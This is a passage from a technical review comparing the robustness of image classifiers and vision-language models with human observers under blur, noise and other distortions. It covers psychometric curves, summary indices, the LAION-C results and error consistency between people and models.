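A hypothetical model C scores 97, 96, 88, 62 and 37%. It beats people at every level and averages 76%, but its squared difference is 0.036, slightly worse than B's. Counting superhuman accuracy as a mismatch makes sense for someone who wants a model of human vision, but not for someone choosing a classifier for a car.

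The published formula compares the model with each person separately, so differences between people add to the score even when the model matches their average. If four people score 60, 68, 72 and 80% at some level, a model that scores exactly 70%, their average, still gets 0.005, ten times as much as model A above. The addition is the same for every model, so it does not affect the ranking.

The scores also exclude the clearest level of each image set, because it does not test unfamiliar images, and every level at which people average less than 20% correct. For blur, this leaves five of eight levels. Errors on clear images therefore do not affect the scores, nor does a model's lead at levels where people mostly guess. Dropping only the heaviest blur from the invented example would lower B's score from 0.035 to 0.024. All 17 image sets have equal weight, and eight of them, such as sketches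 and greyscale photographs, contribute a single condition each, so almost half of the score does not come from curves.

Shen and colleagues instead start from the area under the curve on their Δv scale of visual change. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so the area is simply the average accuracy when all amounts of visual change count equally. This removes the accident of which levels a benchmark includes, but two crossing curves can still have the same area. They therefore add two indices:

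human-relative index = 1 − (people's lead) / (area under people's curve)

superiority index = (model's lead) / (area under the model's curve)

People's lead is the area between the two curves where people are more accurate, and the model's lead is the area where the model is more accurate. If we treat the five levels of the invented example as strips of equal width, people lead model B by 14 + 20 + 10 = 44 points out of a total of 300. The human-relative index is therefore 1 − 44/300 ≈ 0.85.

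The table compares the measures. It reads the threshold and slope off straight lines between neighbouring points instead of a fitted function.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | If a model exceeds people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (people: 60%) | 60% | 60% | 76% | the score improves |
| Mean squared difference | 0.0005 | 0.035 | 0.036 | the score gets worse |
| Human-relative index | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1 | no effect |
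| Superiority index | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.21 | the score improves |
| Level at 50% correct (people: 3.6) | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | the gap widens |
| Points lost per level there (people: 36) | 40 | 10 | 25 | not applicable |

A human-relative index of 1 means only that the model is nowhere worse than people. Their curves can still differ, as Model C shows, so the index is better suited to questions about safety than to questions about human-like vision. When the areas are equal, as for A and B, the two leads are also equal, and the second index adds no information to the first.

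Differences in fitted threshold, slope and lapse rate show what kind of mismatch there is. Model B, for example, has a threshold only 0.4 levels from people's but loses accuracy about a quarter as fast. However, the three differences have different units, so any rule for adding them up would be arbitrary. They can also be large when the curves hardly differ, because slope and lapse rate can offset each other, so it makes sense to report the squared difference as well. Hu and colleagues, who compared midpoints and slopes on their duck–rabbit scale, fitted each observer separately and averaged the parameters. This keeps differences between people's midpoints from making the average human slope look too shallow.

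### Three early networks and the limits of one matched curve

In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people and the three networks did about equally well on images with removed or inverted colours. People did slightly better on images with low contrast, phase noise or an equalised spectrum. Their advantage was larger under uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and three versions of "eidolon" distortion, which scrambles an image locally.

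The researchers then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, some of them on a single kind of degradation. Each network trained on a single kind beat people by a large margin on that kind. On other kinds, the training sometimes helped a little and sometimes did harm. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise recognised objects in uniform noise no better than chance, although the two look similar to people.

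Training on many degradations at once did not make networks accurate on a new one. Two further networks were trained on all but one kind of image, with uniform noise left out for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both reached high accuracy on every kind they had seen, but they classified only 11 to 14% of images correctly on the kind left out. A network trained only on the omitted noise reached over 70%, and guessing gives 6.25%.

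These tests used one intermediate level per degradation, so they compare only single points on the curves. Still, they show that it is risky to infer much from one matched curve. A network could match people closely under eight kinds of degradation and perform close to chance under a ninth. Jang and colleagues later found somewhat more transfer between kinds of noise, but their noise-trained network also improved mainly on the kind it had trained on.

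### Models trained on millions of images

By 2021, researchers had trained models on far more images than ImageNet's 1.3 million. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 image sets, using 85,120 human trials. Twelve sets repeated the earlier degradations. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of artworks, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

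The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images with conflicting shape and texture, and blurred images. Blur was the only one of the twelve original degradations on which people kept their lead.

The table includes some of the 2021 models and one later addition, ViT-22B, from the public leaderboard of *modelvshuman*, the software that accompanies the data. The typical gap is the square root of the accuracy difference.

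| Model | Training images | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy difference | Typical gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B-384 | 4 billion | 79.8 | 0.018 | 13 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.023 | 15 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.035 | 19 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.040 | 20 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50x3 | 14 million | 67.9 | 0.040 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9 | 0.087 | 29 |
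| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4 | 0.118 | 34 |

ViT-L was slightly more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student was far more accurate. But measured by the squared difference, Noisy Student was no closer to people than a BiT-M network whose accuracy was 15 points lower. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, was closer than either. At the lower end of the table, more accurate models are also closer to people, because the weaker models are mostly less accurate than people. Among models that are more accurate than people, the ranking by accuracy no longer matches the ranking by closeness. Another version of ViT-22B has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 83.7%, but is not among the ten most human-like models. The human-likeness ranking also uses two image-by-image measures.

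The amount of training data seemed to matter most. In a regression across the 52 models, larger training sets predicted higher accuracy, while transformers had no significant advantage over convolutional networks once the analysis controlled for the amount of data. The regression can't prove that data caused the improvement, because models with more data often differed in other ways. The kind of training data mattered too. Three versions of SimCLR, a network that learns without labels, did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images. Ordinary networks trained with the same random image alterations did equally well, so the alterations explained the advantage.

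Adversarial training, by contrast, made models worse at handling random damage. Stronger training reduced their accuracy more, and rotating images by 90 degrees cut it by about half.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 human data, comparing it with convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on images and text, including CLIP and BLIP. The models were typically more accurate than people on undistorted and slightly distorted images. Under strong blur, people were often more accurate, so the curves cross. In an average over blur levels, the models' lead on clear images would partly offset people's lead on strongly blurred ones. For high-pass filtering and low contrast, the ranking of people and models changed much less between moderate and strong distortion. People's accuracy also varied less across kinds of distortion than the models' did.

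### Crossing curves in an online experiment

Shen and colleagues compared 7,718 online participants with 21 models under 14 kinds of corruption. No model fully matched people's accuracy over the whole range of visual change, and the largest gaps were for blur.

For Gaussian noise, the three best models were DINOv2-giant, DeiT-B and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt. None reached a human-relative index of 1 for accuracy, but all three had a superiority index above zero because they beat people when Δv was above 0.85. People's accuracy was already falling quickly in that range. The models' lead covered at most 15% of the scale and was mostly small, so it hardly affected the area under the curve.

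Two summary numbers can rank models in opposite orders, as they did for DeiT-B and the smaller DeiT-S under uniform noise. DeiT-B had the higher human-relative index, but DeiT-S had the higher superiority index. Below a Δv of 0.8, DeiT-B was more accurate and closer to people. Above 0.8, its accuracy quickly dropped well below that of DeiT-S. A user would therefore choose DeiT-B for light noise and DeiT-S for heavy noise.

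Gaussian and uniform noise affected people equally. The models' curves for the two were also similar up to a Δv of about 0.8, but above that the models did better in uniform noise. So a model that matches people in one kind of noise may not match them in another that people find equally hard.

The two indices and the area also reveal how well people did, because the region under both curves is the same whichever curve one starts from:

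human area × human-relative index = model area × (1 − superiority index)

Under glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, a standard ResNet-50 had an area of 0.468, a human-relative index of 0.569 and a superiority index of 0.003. These values imply a human area of 0.468 × 0.997 / 0.569 ≈ 0.82, or an average accuracy of 82% for people against 47% for the network. After the researchers retrained the network on about 12,000 images with continuously varying damage, its area rose to 0.647, which closed about half of the gap. Its superiority index rose to 0.024, so it beat people over a slightly larger region but was still well behind on average.

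Shen and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning how often an observer gives the same answer to a damaged image as to the original. Three models matched or beat people on this measure over the full range of Gaussian noise. However, the comparison favours models because no participant saw the same photograph twice. Human consistency therefore had to be calculated from different people's answers, and people sometimes disagree even about clear pictures. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer when the image is undamaged. This probably explains why every model beat people at low levels of damage.

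### LAION-C: distortions that models have probably not seen

Models that train on images from the web have already seen plenty of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that good results on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with the damage. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web:

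- Mosaic: other pictures of similar colour replace each tile of the image.
- Vertical lines: short coloured line segments redraw the image.
- Glitched: strips of the image and its colour channels shift sideways.
- Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes: hundreds of circles, stars and squares cover the image.
- Stickers: small patches from other photographs cover the image.

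Each distortion has five levels, which the researchers adjusted until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer performed at chance on the hardest level. They tested 58 classifiers and two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the laboratory, 19 people completed 11,400 trials with 16 categories. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to answer.

| Accuracy over five levels (%) | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
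|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest average. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The "best person" column is a composite of the highest human score for each distortion. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. Taking the highest of six scores, each based on 300 trials, can add about three points by luck alone. The models' lead over real individuals is therefore larger than in the last row.

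EVA-G's average was 20.5 points above the average person's, but over 19 of those points came from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On mosaic and glitched images, it was no better than the average person. The shapes and stickers hid between about 62 and 93% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognised the category from what remained of the background. If so, those models scored higher without being better at recognising the object itself.

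The two vision-language models are a real example of the same contrast as the invented one, but across kinds of distortion instead of levels. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy is only 3 points from the average person's, while GPT-4o's is 7 points away. But the typical gap across the six distortions, calculated as before from the mean squared difference, is 21 points for Gemini and 15 for GPT-4o. Gemini therefore looks more human-like by average accuracy, but GPT-4o does when scores are compared distortion by distortion.

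Averaging over levels also hides how accuracy declines. One large vision transformer scored 89, 72, 36, 14 and 15% on the five levels of mosaic and 80, 70, 51, 36 and 19% on those of vertical lines. The averages, 45 and 51%, are fairly close, but accuracy on mosaic fell mostly between the second and fourth levels, while accuracy on vertical lines fell more evenly.

### Why the last two comparisons disagree

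Shen and colleagues found that no model fully matched people, but a year later Li and colleagues found that the best models equalled or beat the best people. Viewing time and testing conditions are unlikely to explain the different results, because both should have favoured people in Li and colleagues' LAION-C experiment. Participants in that experiment had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, compared with 0.2 seconds in Shen and colleagues' online experiment. They also sat in a dark laboratory at a fixed distance from a good screen, while the online participants used their own equipment and may have been less attentive.

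The difference in models is a more plausible reason. At least eight of the 21 models in the online study were versions of ResNet-50, and its CLIP model was fairly small. LAION-C included larger transformers with more varied training. But DINOv2-giant, which topped the ImageNet-C leaderboard at the time, was also in the online study and still did worse than people, so newer models are probably not the whole explanation.

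The online study and LAION-C also used different kinds of damage. Blur made up a large part of the online study but is absent from LAION-C, and people have outperformed models on blur in every large comparison since 2018. Half of the LAION-C distortions either hide most of the object or change its brightness in a pattern that confuses people but barely affects models. A benchmark with five kinds of blur and another with two kinds of dense occlusion could rank the same people and model in opposite orders.

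The choice of damage levels also affects the comparison. On the Δv scale, people remain accurate until most of the visual information is gone, and much of the area under the human curve comes from lightly and moderately damaged images. The LAION-C levels run from easy to chance, and several are so hard that people get few images right. The LAION-C levels therefore give more of an advantage to models that do best relative to people on heavily damaged images.

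The two studies also used different standards. To match people fully in the online study, a model had to be at least as accurate as people at every level of every corruption. EVA-G is far ahead of people in average accuracy on LAION-C, but it would fail this test there. Its average for mosaic is below the average person's, so it must be behind on at least one level.

### Vision-language models in 2026

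The LAION-C scores probably understate what vision-language models can now do, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and current models are much stronger. More recent tests give some idea of how well current models perform, but they measure other abilities or lack a human curve.

*SpaceDG* (May 2026) tests models and people on questions about the spatial layout of scenes in clean and degraded images. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best proprietary model tested, answered 63.1% correctly on clean images and 56.7% on degraded ones. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, fell from 52.9% to 47.7%. People scored 80.4% on clean images, and severe degradation made the task harder for them too. The models lost only five or six points to degradation but were already at least 17 points behind people on clean images. Most of their gap from clean human performance is therefore present at the clean end of the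 curve, where better tolerance of blur or noise would not help.

In November 2026, *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* tested open models at several levels of image damage, which is closer to a psychometric curve. Tasks included reading text and charts, finding small details and recognising attributes. The researchers lowered the resolution in six steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height, and applied blur, compression, occlusion and noise at five levels each. They compared each model's loss of accuracy with the loss it had predicted for itself. In every condition, the average loss of the other open models predicted nearly every model's loss better than its own prediction did. The models' declines therefore have something in common. The same images and levels would suit a human experiment.

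Another November benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), uses visual tasks that people find easy, without degrading the images. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, solving 65.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. All eight did worst at grounding (linking a description to the right place in the image), with scores between 11.6% and 31.7%.

The benchmark kept only tasks that people had solved, so its design gives people some advantage. Tasks chosen because models solve them would make people look worse. Even so, a current model can fail on undamaged images that people find easy, and these failures are concentrated in particular skills. On such tasks, a model's curve would start well below people's. A comparison that leaves out the clearest level, as the 2021 accuracy difference does, would not show this gap where it is easiest to interpret.

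## What a matched curve does and does not show

The case for judging models by their whole curves has four premises:

1. Robustness is how performance changes as images degrade.
2. An average over levels of degradation hides this change.
3. Human performance is the right standard.
4. Observers with the same curves see in similar ways.

If all four claims are true, a model whose curves follow people's is robust in the way people are, and average accuracy is a poor substitute for comparing the curves. But not everyone needs all four. An engineer who wants a camera to work in fog doesn't need equal curves to mean similar vision, though a vision scientist does.

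### Failures that blur and noise curves miss

One objection to the first premise is that images can change in ways that have little to do with blur, noise or occlusion. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews two such changes that networks handle badly.

A matched noise curve does not show that a network can resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to mislead a particular network. Wichmann and Geirhos altered a photograph of bananas, changing no pixel by more than 1% of the range from black to white. ResNet-50 then classified it as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the pattern they added. The weakest random noise in the laboratory experiments changes pixels by up to 3%, so a network could do well at every level of a noise curve and still fail on a much fainter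 calculated pattern. The curve averages over random patterns, and a random pattern is extremely unlikely to be one of the harmful ones.

Unusual viewpoints can also make networks misclassify intact objects. In one experiment that Wichmann and Geirhos describe, researchers searched for angles that would cause these errors. Accuracy was typically 70 to 80% on ordinary photographs, but from these angles it fell below 20% for most networks and below 50% for the best one. People can easily recognize the objects in the published examples.

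One reply is that a curve measures robustness to one kind of damage, and any claim based on it should name that kind. Other changes can have their own curves, such as one that plots accuracy against the angle of rotation. A human curve for adversarial patterns is hard to obtain, though, because the usual methods calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer, and nobody can do this for a person. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change as small as 1% could make people see the bananas as a crocodile. If they are right, the human curve would be flat over a range in which an ordinary network's accuracy collapses.

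### When an average is enough

Anyone who only wants a classifier to make few mistakes may not need a curve. The expected number of mistakes depends on average accuracy, weighted by how often each level of damage occurs. In the invented blur example, models A and B both average 60% when all five levels count equally. If a camera takes 90% of its pictures under the lightest blur and 4, 3, 2 and 1% under the heavier levels, A gets 92% right and B gets 78%. Someone buying a classifier for that camera can choose A without knowing its threshold or slope.

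However, calculating this average requires the accuracy at each level, and the result changes with the weights. If the camera takes 90% of its pictures under the heaviest blur and the other shares are reversed too, A gets 17% right and B gets 42%. A published average with equal weights would not help either buyer, because the accuracy at each level cannot be recovered from it. With the curve, a buyer can calculate the average for any set of weights.

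### People as a minimum and people as a target

Whether human performance is the right standard depends on what the model is for. To meet a safety requirement, a system should recognise whatever people can, and doing better is welcome. In a model of human vision, recognising objects that people miss counts as a mismatch, just as missing objects that people recognise does.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the one-sided aim into requirements that software can check. About 2,000 people saw photographs online for 200 ms each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 altered photographs for each and five answers per photograph. They collected the same number of answers for the originals, making 80,000 in all.

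They measured the changes on an earlier version of the Δv scale, which runs from 0 to 1. For each kind of change, they estimated how large it can get before people become significantly less accurate than on the originals, and how large it can get before people's answers to the altered and original photographs agree significantly less often.

| Change | Δv at which accuracy drops | Δv at which agreement drops |
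|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerated a great deal of blur, compression and noise, partly because deciding whether a picture contains a car is easier than choosing among 16 categories. They would probably tolerate less in a harder task.

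The first requirement is that a system must be at least as accurate within the range of image changes that people tolerate as it is on the original images. The second is that it must keep its answers as often as it does when the change is barely visible. Hu and colleagues also pass a system that does better than required.

These requirements use only the point on the human curve where people start to do worse, not their threshold, slope or accuracy on clear images. A classifier that is right on 80% of clear images and stays at 80% throughout the tolerated range would pass, even if people were right on 95%. A safety engineer would therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on clear images.

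None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The seven models for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, fell short in accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, while the six ImageNet models fell short by about half a point or less. One of the ImageNet models, ResNet-50, scored 99.5% on the originals and 99.1% in Gaussian noise within the tolerated range. Given the reported uncertainty, it could have passed only by scoring about one point higher in noise than on the originals, which would be more than 100%. Its failure is therefore little evidence of a real weakness, and a larger sample would be needed to tell whether it has one.

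Wichmann and Geirhos support the two-sided aim by distinguishing tools from models. A tool only has to work well, so superhuman accuracy is an advantage. A model of vision embodies a theory of how people see. If people recognise 12% of heavily blurred objects and the model recognises 40%, the model is using information that people cannot or do not use, and the theory is wrong on that point. Wichmann and Geirhos also separate prediction from explanation. A network with millions of connections may predict people's answers well without explaining why people give them.

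The human standard may depend on how long people see each picture. They usually get 200 ms, and *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* acknowledges that they might do better with more time. A driver can look at a shape in the fog for longer than that, so a safety requirement for cars based on brief glimpses may be too lenient. Tests used to set such a requirement should give people as much time as the job allows. The short exposure is appropriate for testing a model of rapid recognition, because that is what the model is meant to describe.

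### Measuring whether two observers make the same errors

The claim that equal curves mean similar vision is the weakest of the four, because two observers can be equally accurate at every level of degradation and still fail on different photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed testing for this by measuring how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same image.

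Some agreement arises by chance. If the observers are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on a share

p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares the observed agreement, p_obs, with this value:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Suppose two observers are each right on 70 of 100 images. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 58 images on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The table shows three possible pairs of observers.

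| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Independent | 49 | 9 | 42 | 58% | 0 |
| Never on the same image | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | −0.43 |

The last value is (0.40 − 0.58)/0.42. All three pairs have the same accuracy, and if their accuracy also matched at every level of blur, their psychometric curves would be identical.

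Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a simple interpretation of error consistency (κ) for observers with equal accuracy. If one observer copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some share of the images and is right or wrong independently on the rest, κ equals the share copied. A κ of 0.3 therefore corresponds to copying on 30% of the images.

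When the accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1. If one observer is right on 90% of images and the other on 60%, they can agree on at most 70%, and only if the first is right on every image that the second gets right. Chance agreement is 58%, so κ can be at most 0.12/0.42 ≈ 0.29. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 however the other performs. Curve matching is therefore useful even to someone who cares mainly about errors. If a model's curve follows people's, its accuracy is similar to theirs at each level of degradation, so a low κ cannot be due to a difference in accuracy.

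A high κ does not prove that two observers use similar strategies, although observers that do must make similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result.

### How far people's and models' errors overlap

Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to networks trained on ImageNet. One of their tests used images with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People's κ with each other was 0.331, while ResNet-50's κ with people was 0.068. CORnet-S, which has feedback loops and was designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other, which means they made largely the same errors despite their different designs.

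In 2021, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 image sets. According to Wichmann and Geirhos's summary of the result, even the best models were about half as consistent with people as people were with each other.

More accurate models also made more human-like errors on the five image sets where people were still ahead of the best models, such as sketches and blurred images, but not on the other twelve. The limit on κ may explain part of this. On the first five sets, any gain in a model's accuracy brought it closer to people and allowed a higher κ. On the other twelve, the best models were already more accurate than people, so further gains widened the gap in accuracy.

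In February 2026, Wolff and colleagues brought a large CLIP model, ViT-H-14, much closer to people without retraining it. They blurred the images before giving them to the model, to imitate the loss of fine detail in human vision. The table also includes Imagen, an image generator that can serve as a classifier and held the previous record.

| | κ with people | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
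| People | 0.43 | 72 |
| ViT-H-14, blurred images | 0.37 | 72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71 |
| ViT-H-14, original images | 0.28 | 78 |
| ViT-22B-384 | 0.26 | 80 |

The blur made the model both less accurate and more human-like. Matching people's average accuracy is not enough to explain the increased similarity, because Imagen also matches it but has a lower κ. A useful control would lower ViT-H-14's accuracy to 72% in a way that does not resemble human vision, for example by removing coarse detail instead of fine detail.

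Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest κ any model could reach on these data is 0.674, and only with an accuracy of 67%. This maximum is above people's own 0.43 because an ideal model could follow the majority on each image, while every person also makes errors of their own. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible κ approaches zero. The one-sided and two-sided aims therefore conflict, since a model that recognises everything, though ideal for a car, can't predict people's mistakes.

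### How certain the comparisons are

Most early studies reported κ without a confidence interval, although it can vary a lot by chance. On 160 images, two observers with independent errors will get a κ at least 0.15 from zero about one time in twenty. In simulations, Klein and colleagues found that a 95% interval is about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, which is roughly the gap between people and models in 2021.

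A reanalysis of the 2021 data drew trials at random with replacement 10,000 times, recalculating every score each time. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with any model. The ranking of the models was less certain, because the interval for every model's score overlapped with its neighbours', and on average the resampling reversed the order of about 6% of pairs of models. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten models except the leader could have been second.

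Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. They advise against going above 90%, where there are too few errors to compare. These conditions are hard to meet when measuring κ separately at each level of a curve, because a typical experiment has 160 to 640 images per level and people may be right on more than 90% of them at the clearest levels. It makes sense to concentrate trials on a few levels near the middle of the human curve.

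### Error agreement at different levels of difficulty

Averaging κ over levels can hide a change in ranking between levels, just as averaging accuracy can. Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people in their near regime (moderately hard for people) and their far regime (harder still). They averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement, then divided the result by the value for pairs of people. Misclassification agreement is how often two observers choose the same wrong category for images they both get wrong, corrected for chance.

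| Regime | Closest to people | Further from people |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The differences between the two columns are statistically significant in both regimes. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and transformers, but the results and abstract support the order in the table.) Averaging over both regimes would make the two families look more alike than they are.

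These rankings may partly reflect differences in accuracy. In the near regime, transformers are often more accurate than people, which limits their κ. In the far regime, convolutional networks have a κ close to zero under blur and uniform noise, where their accuracy is also low. If people are right on 50% of images at some level and a network is right on 10%, κ can be at most 0.2. Comparing models at levels where each matches people's accuracy would show how much of the ranking remains.

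Training may also explain the differences between model families. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained only on ImageNet, whereas the vision-language models were trained on far more images, paired with text. Xu and colleagues say it is unclear whether architecture or training causes the differences.

They also found that under moderate distortion, people tend to fail on the same images and often give the same wrong answer, perhaps because the damaged picture suggests a particular category. Under stronger distortion, their errors vary more from person to person. At very low contrast, people mostly recognise the same images, but their wrong answers on the rest hardly agree.

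No model in this comparison came close to the agreement between people. The comparison did not include a model with blurred input like the one Wolff and colleagues tested.

### Predicting the wrong answer

Error consistency doesn't measure which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a model calls it a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. A model that sees as people do should also give the same wrong answers.

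In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) tested whether vision-language models can learn these confusions from human data. Hou used four small models, two of them specially trained to choose from a fixed list of options, and trained one copy of each on the answers that people gave in the 2021 experiments and another on the correct answers. Each training set left out one type of image: blurred images, images with uniform noise, or sketches. Three training runs for each combination of model and omitted type gave 36 comparisons.

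The main score was the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the answer a person gave. A lower score means better predictions. On the omitted type of image, training on human answers gave the better score in all 36 comparisons, statistically clearly in 32.

To check whether the models had learned something about individual images, Hou also trained two of them on shuffled answers, giving each photograph people's answers to another photograph of the same category and condition. In all 18 comparisons, models trained on the real answers better predicted people's choices on the omitted type, so the benefit did not come only from learning which categories people often confuse.

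The results were different in ImageNet16H, a separate experiment in which 145 people classified 4,800 images with varying amounts of phase noise. The models trained on correct answers predicted people's choices better than those trained on human answers in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were unclear. However, when a person made an error, the models trained on human answers chose the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often.

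Training on human answers therefore improved the prediction of specific mistakes but usually made the overall predictions worse in the new experiment. The images, people and procedure all changed at once, so we cannot tell which caused the reversal. Hou did not fit psychometric curves, but the study also gives reason for caution about curve matching, because a model can predict people well on a type of image it has never trained on and still do worse when the experiment changes.

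### Could a model simply be trained to fit the curve?

A fitted psychometric curve has only three or four parameters, so a model can easily match the human curve without seeing as people do. Suppose that at some level of noise people are right on 60% of images and a model is right on 90%. Making the model answer wrongly on a random third of the images it recognises would lower its accuracy to 60%, and similar changes at every level would reproduce the whole human curve. But most of the model's errors would then be random. Even if people had missed every image that the model originally got wrong, error consistency (κ) would fall from 0.29 to about 0.17.

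A network trained on noisy photographs may reach the human threshold because it has learned to remove that particular noise. This is not necessarily a problem for a safety requirement. If a car's camera recognises pedestrians in fog because its designers trained it on fog, that is acceptable, provided that the test fog resembles real fog. Such training is more of a problem when the match is supposed to be evidence about human vision, or about how well the model will handle damage that nobody foresaw.

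The remedy is to test the model on something that played no part in the fitting. New photographs are the minimum, but they only rule out memory of particular pictures. A test on a whole kind of damage left out of training is much harder to pass. The networks trained in 2018 on many kinds of degradation still performed close to chance on the one kind of noise missing from their training. For models trained on images from the web, it is hard to be sure that any common kind of damage is new, which is a reason to use artificial distortions. Ideally, someone other than the model's designers would choose the distortion after training has finished.

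Designers can also test a model on measures they left out when building it. If they built it using only people's average accuracy at each level, they can check the image-level thresholds, the error consistency and the specific wrong answers. The model with deliberate random errors would match people's average accuracy but fail the other three checks. If the designers had also trained the model to reproduce people's errors, those errors would no longer be an independent check, at least for the same people and images.

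In their work on blurred input, Wolff and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the filter that would make ViT-H-14's errors most like people's. The filter had 12,544 adjustable values, and the algorithm fitted them to all the available images, fewer than 12,000, leaving none for testing. The resulting κ was 0.38, only slightly above the 0.37 from ordinary Gaussian blur. Without separate test images, we can't tell whether even this small gain would hold on new images.

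Wolff and colleagues also tried a filter based on measurements published in 1979 of how well people detect briefly shown stripes of different widths. The filter gave a κ of 0.365, even though nobody had adjusted the measurements to fit the recognition data. This is better evidence that the loss of fine detail in human vision explains some of people's errors.

In a new experiment, Hou tested the same CLIP model on ImageNet16H, with and without a blur of 2.5 pixels. Without blur, it predicted people's choices better than the models trained on human answers in 29 of 36 comparisons. With blur, it did worse than those models in all 36. The blur that made its errors more human-like in the 2021 experiments made its predictions worse in this one. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the two studies used different scores and a filter suited to a 200 ms glimpse may not suit another procedure.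 But the benefit of the blur may be limited to particular viewing conditions.

Deliberately changing those conditions would be a better test. When people look for longer, they become relatively less sensitive to very coarse patterns and more sensitive to finer ones. If the filter represents this part of human vision, then once it is adjusted for the new viewing time it should predict, without further fitting, how people's curves and errors change. Wolff and colleagues point out that this experiment would be difficult, because with more time people make fewer errors, move their eyes, and more often fail because their attention lapses. Stronger degradation could raise the number of errors again, and a display that follows the viewer's gaze could reduce the effect of eye movements.
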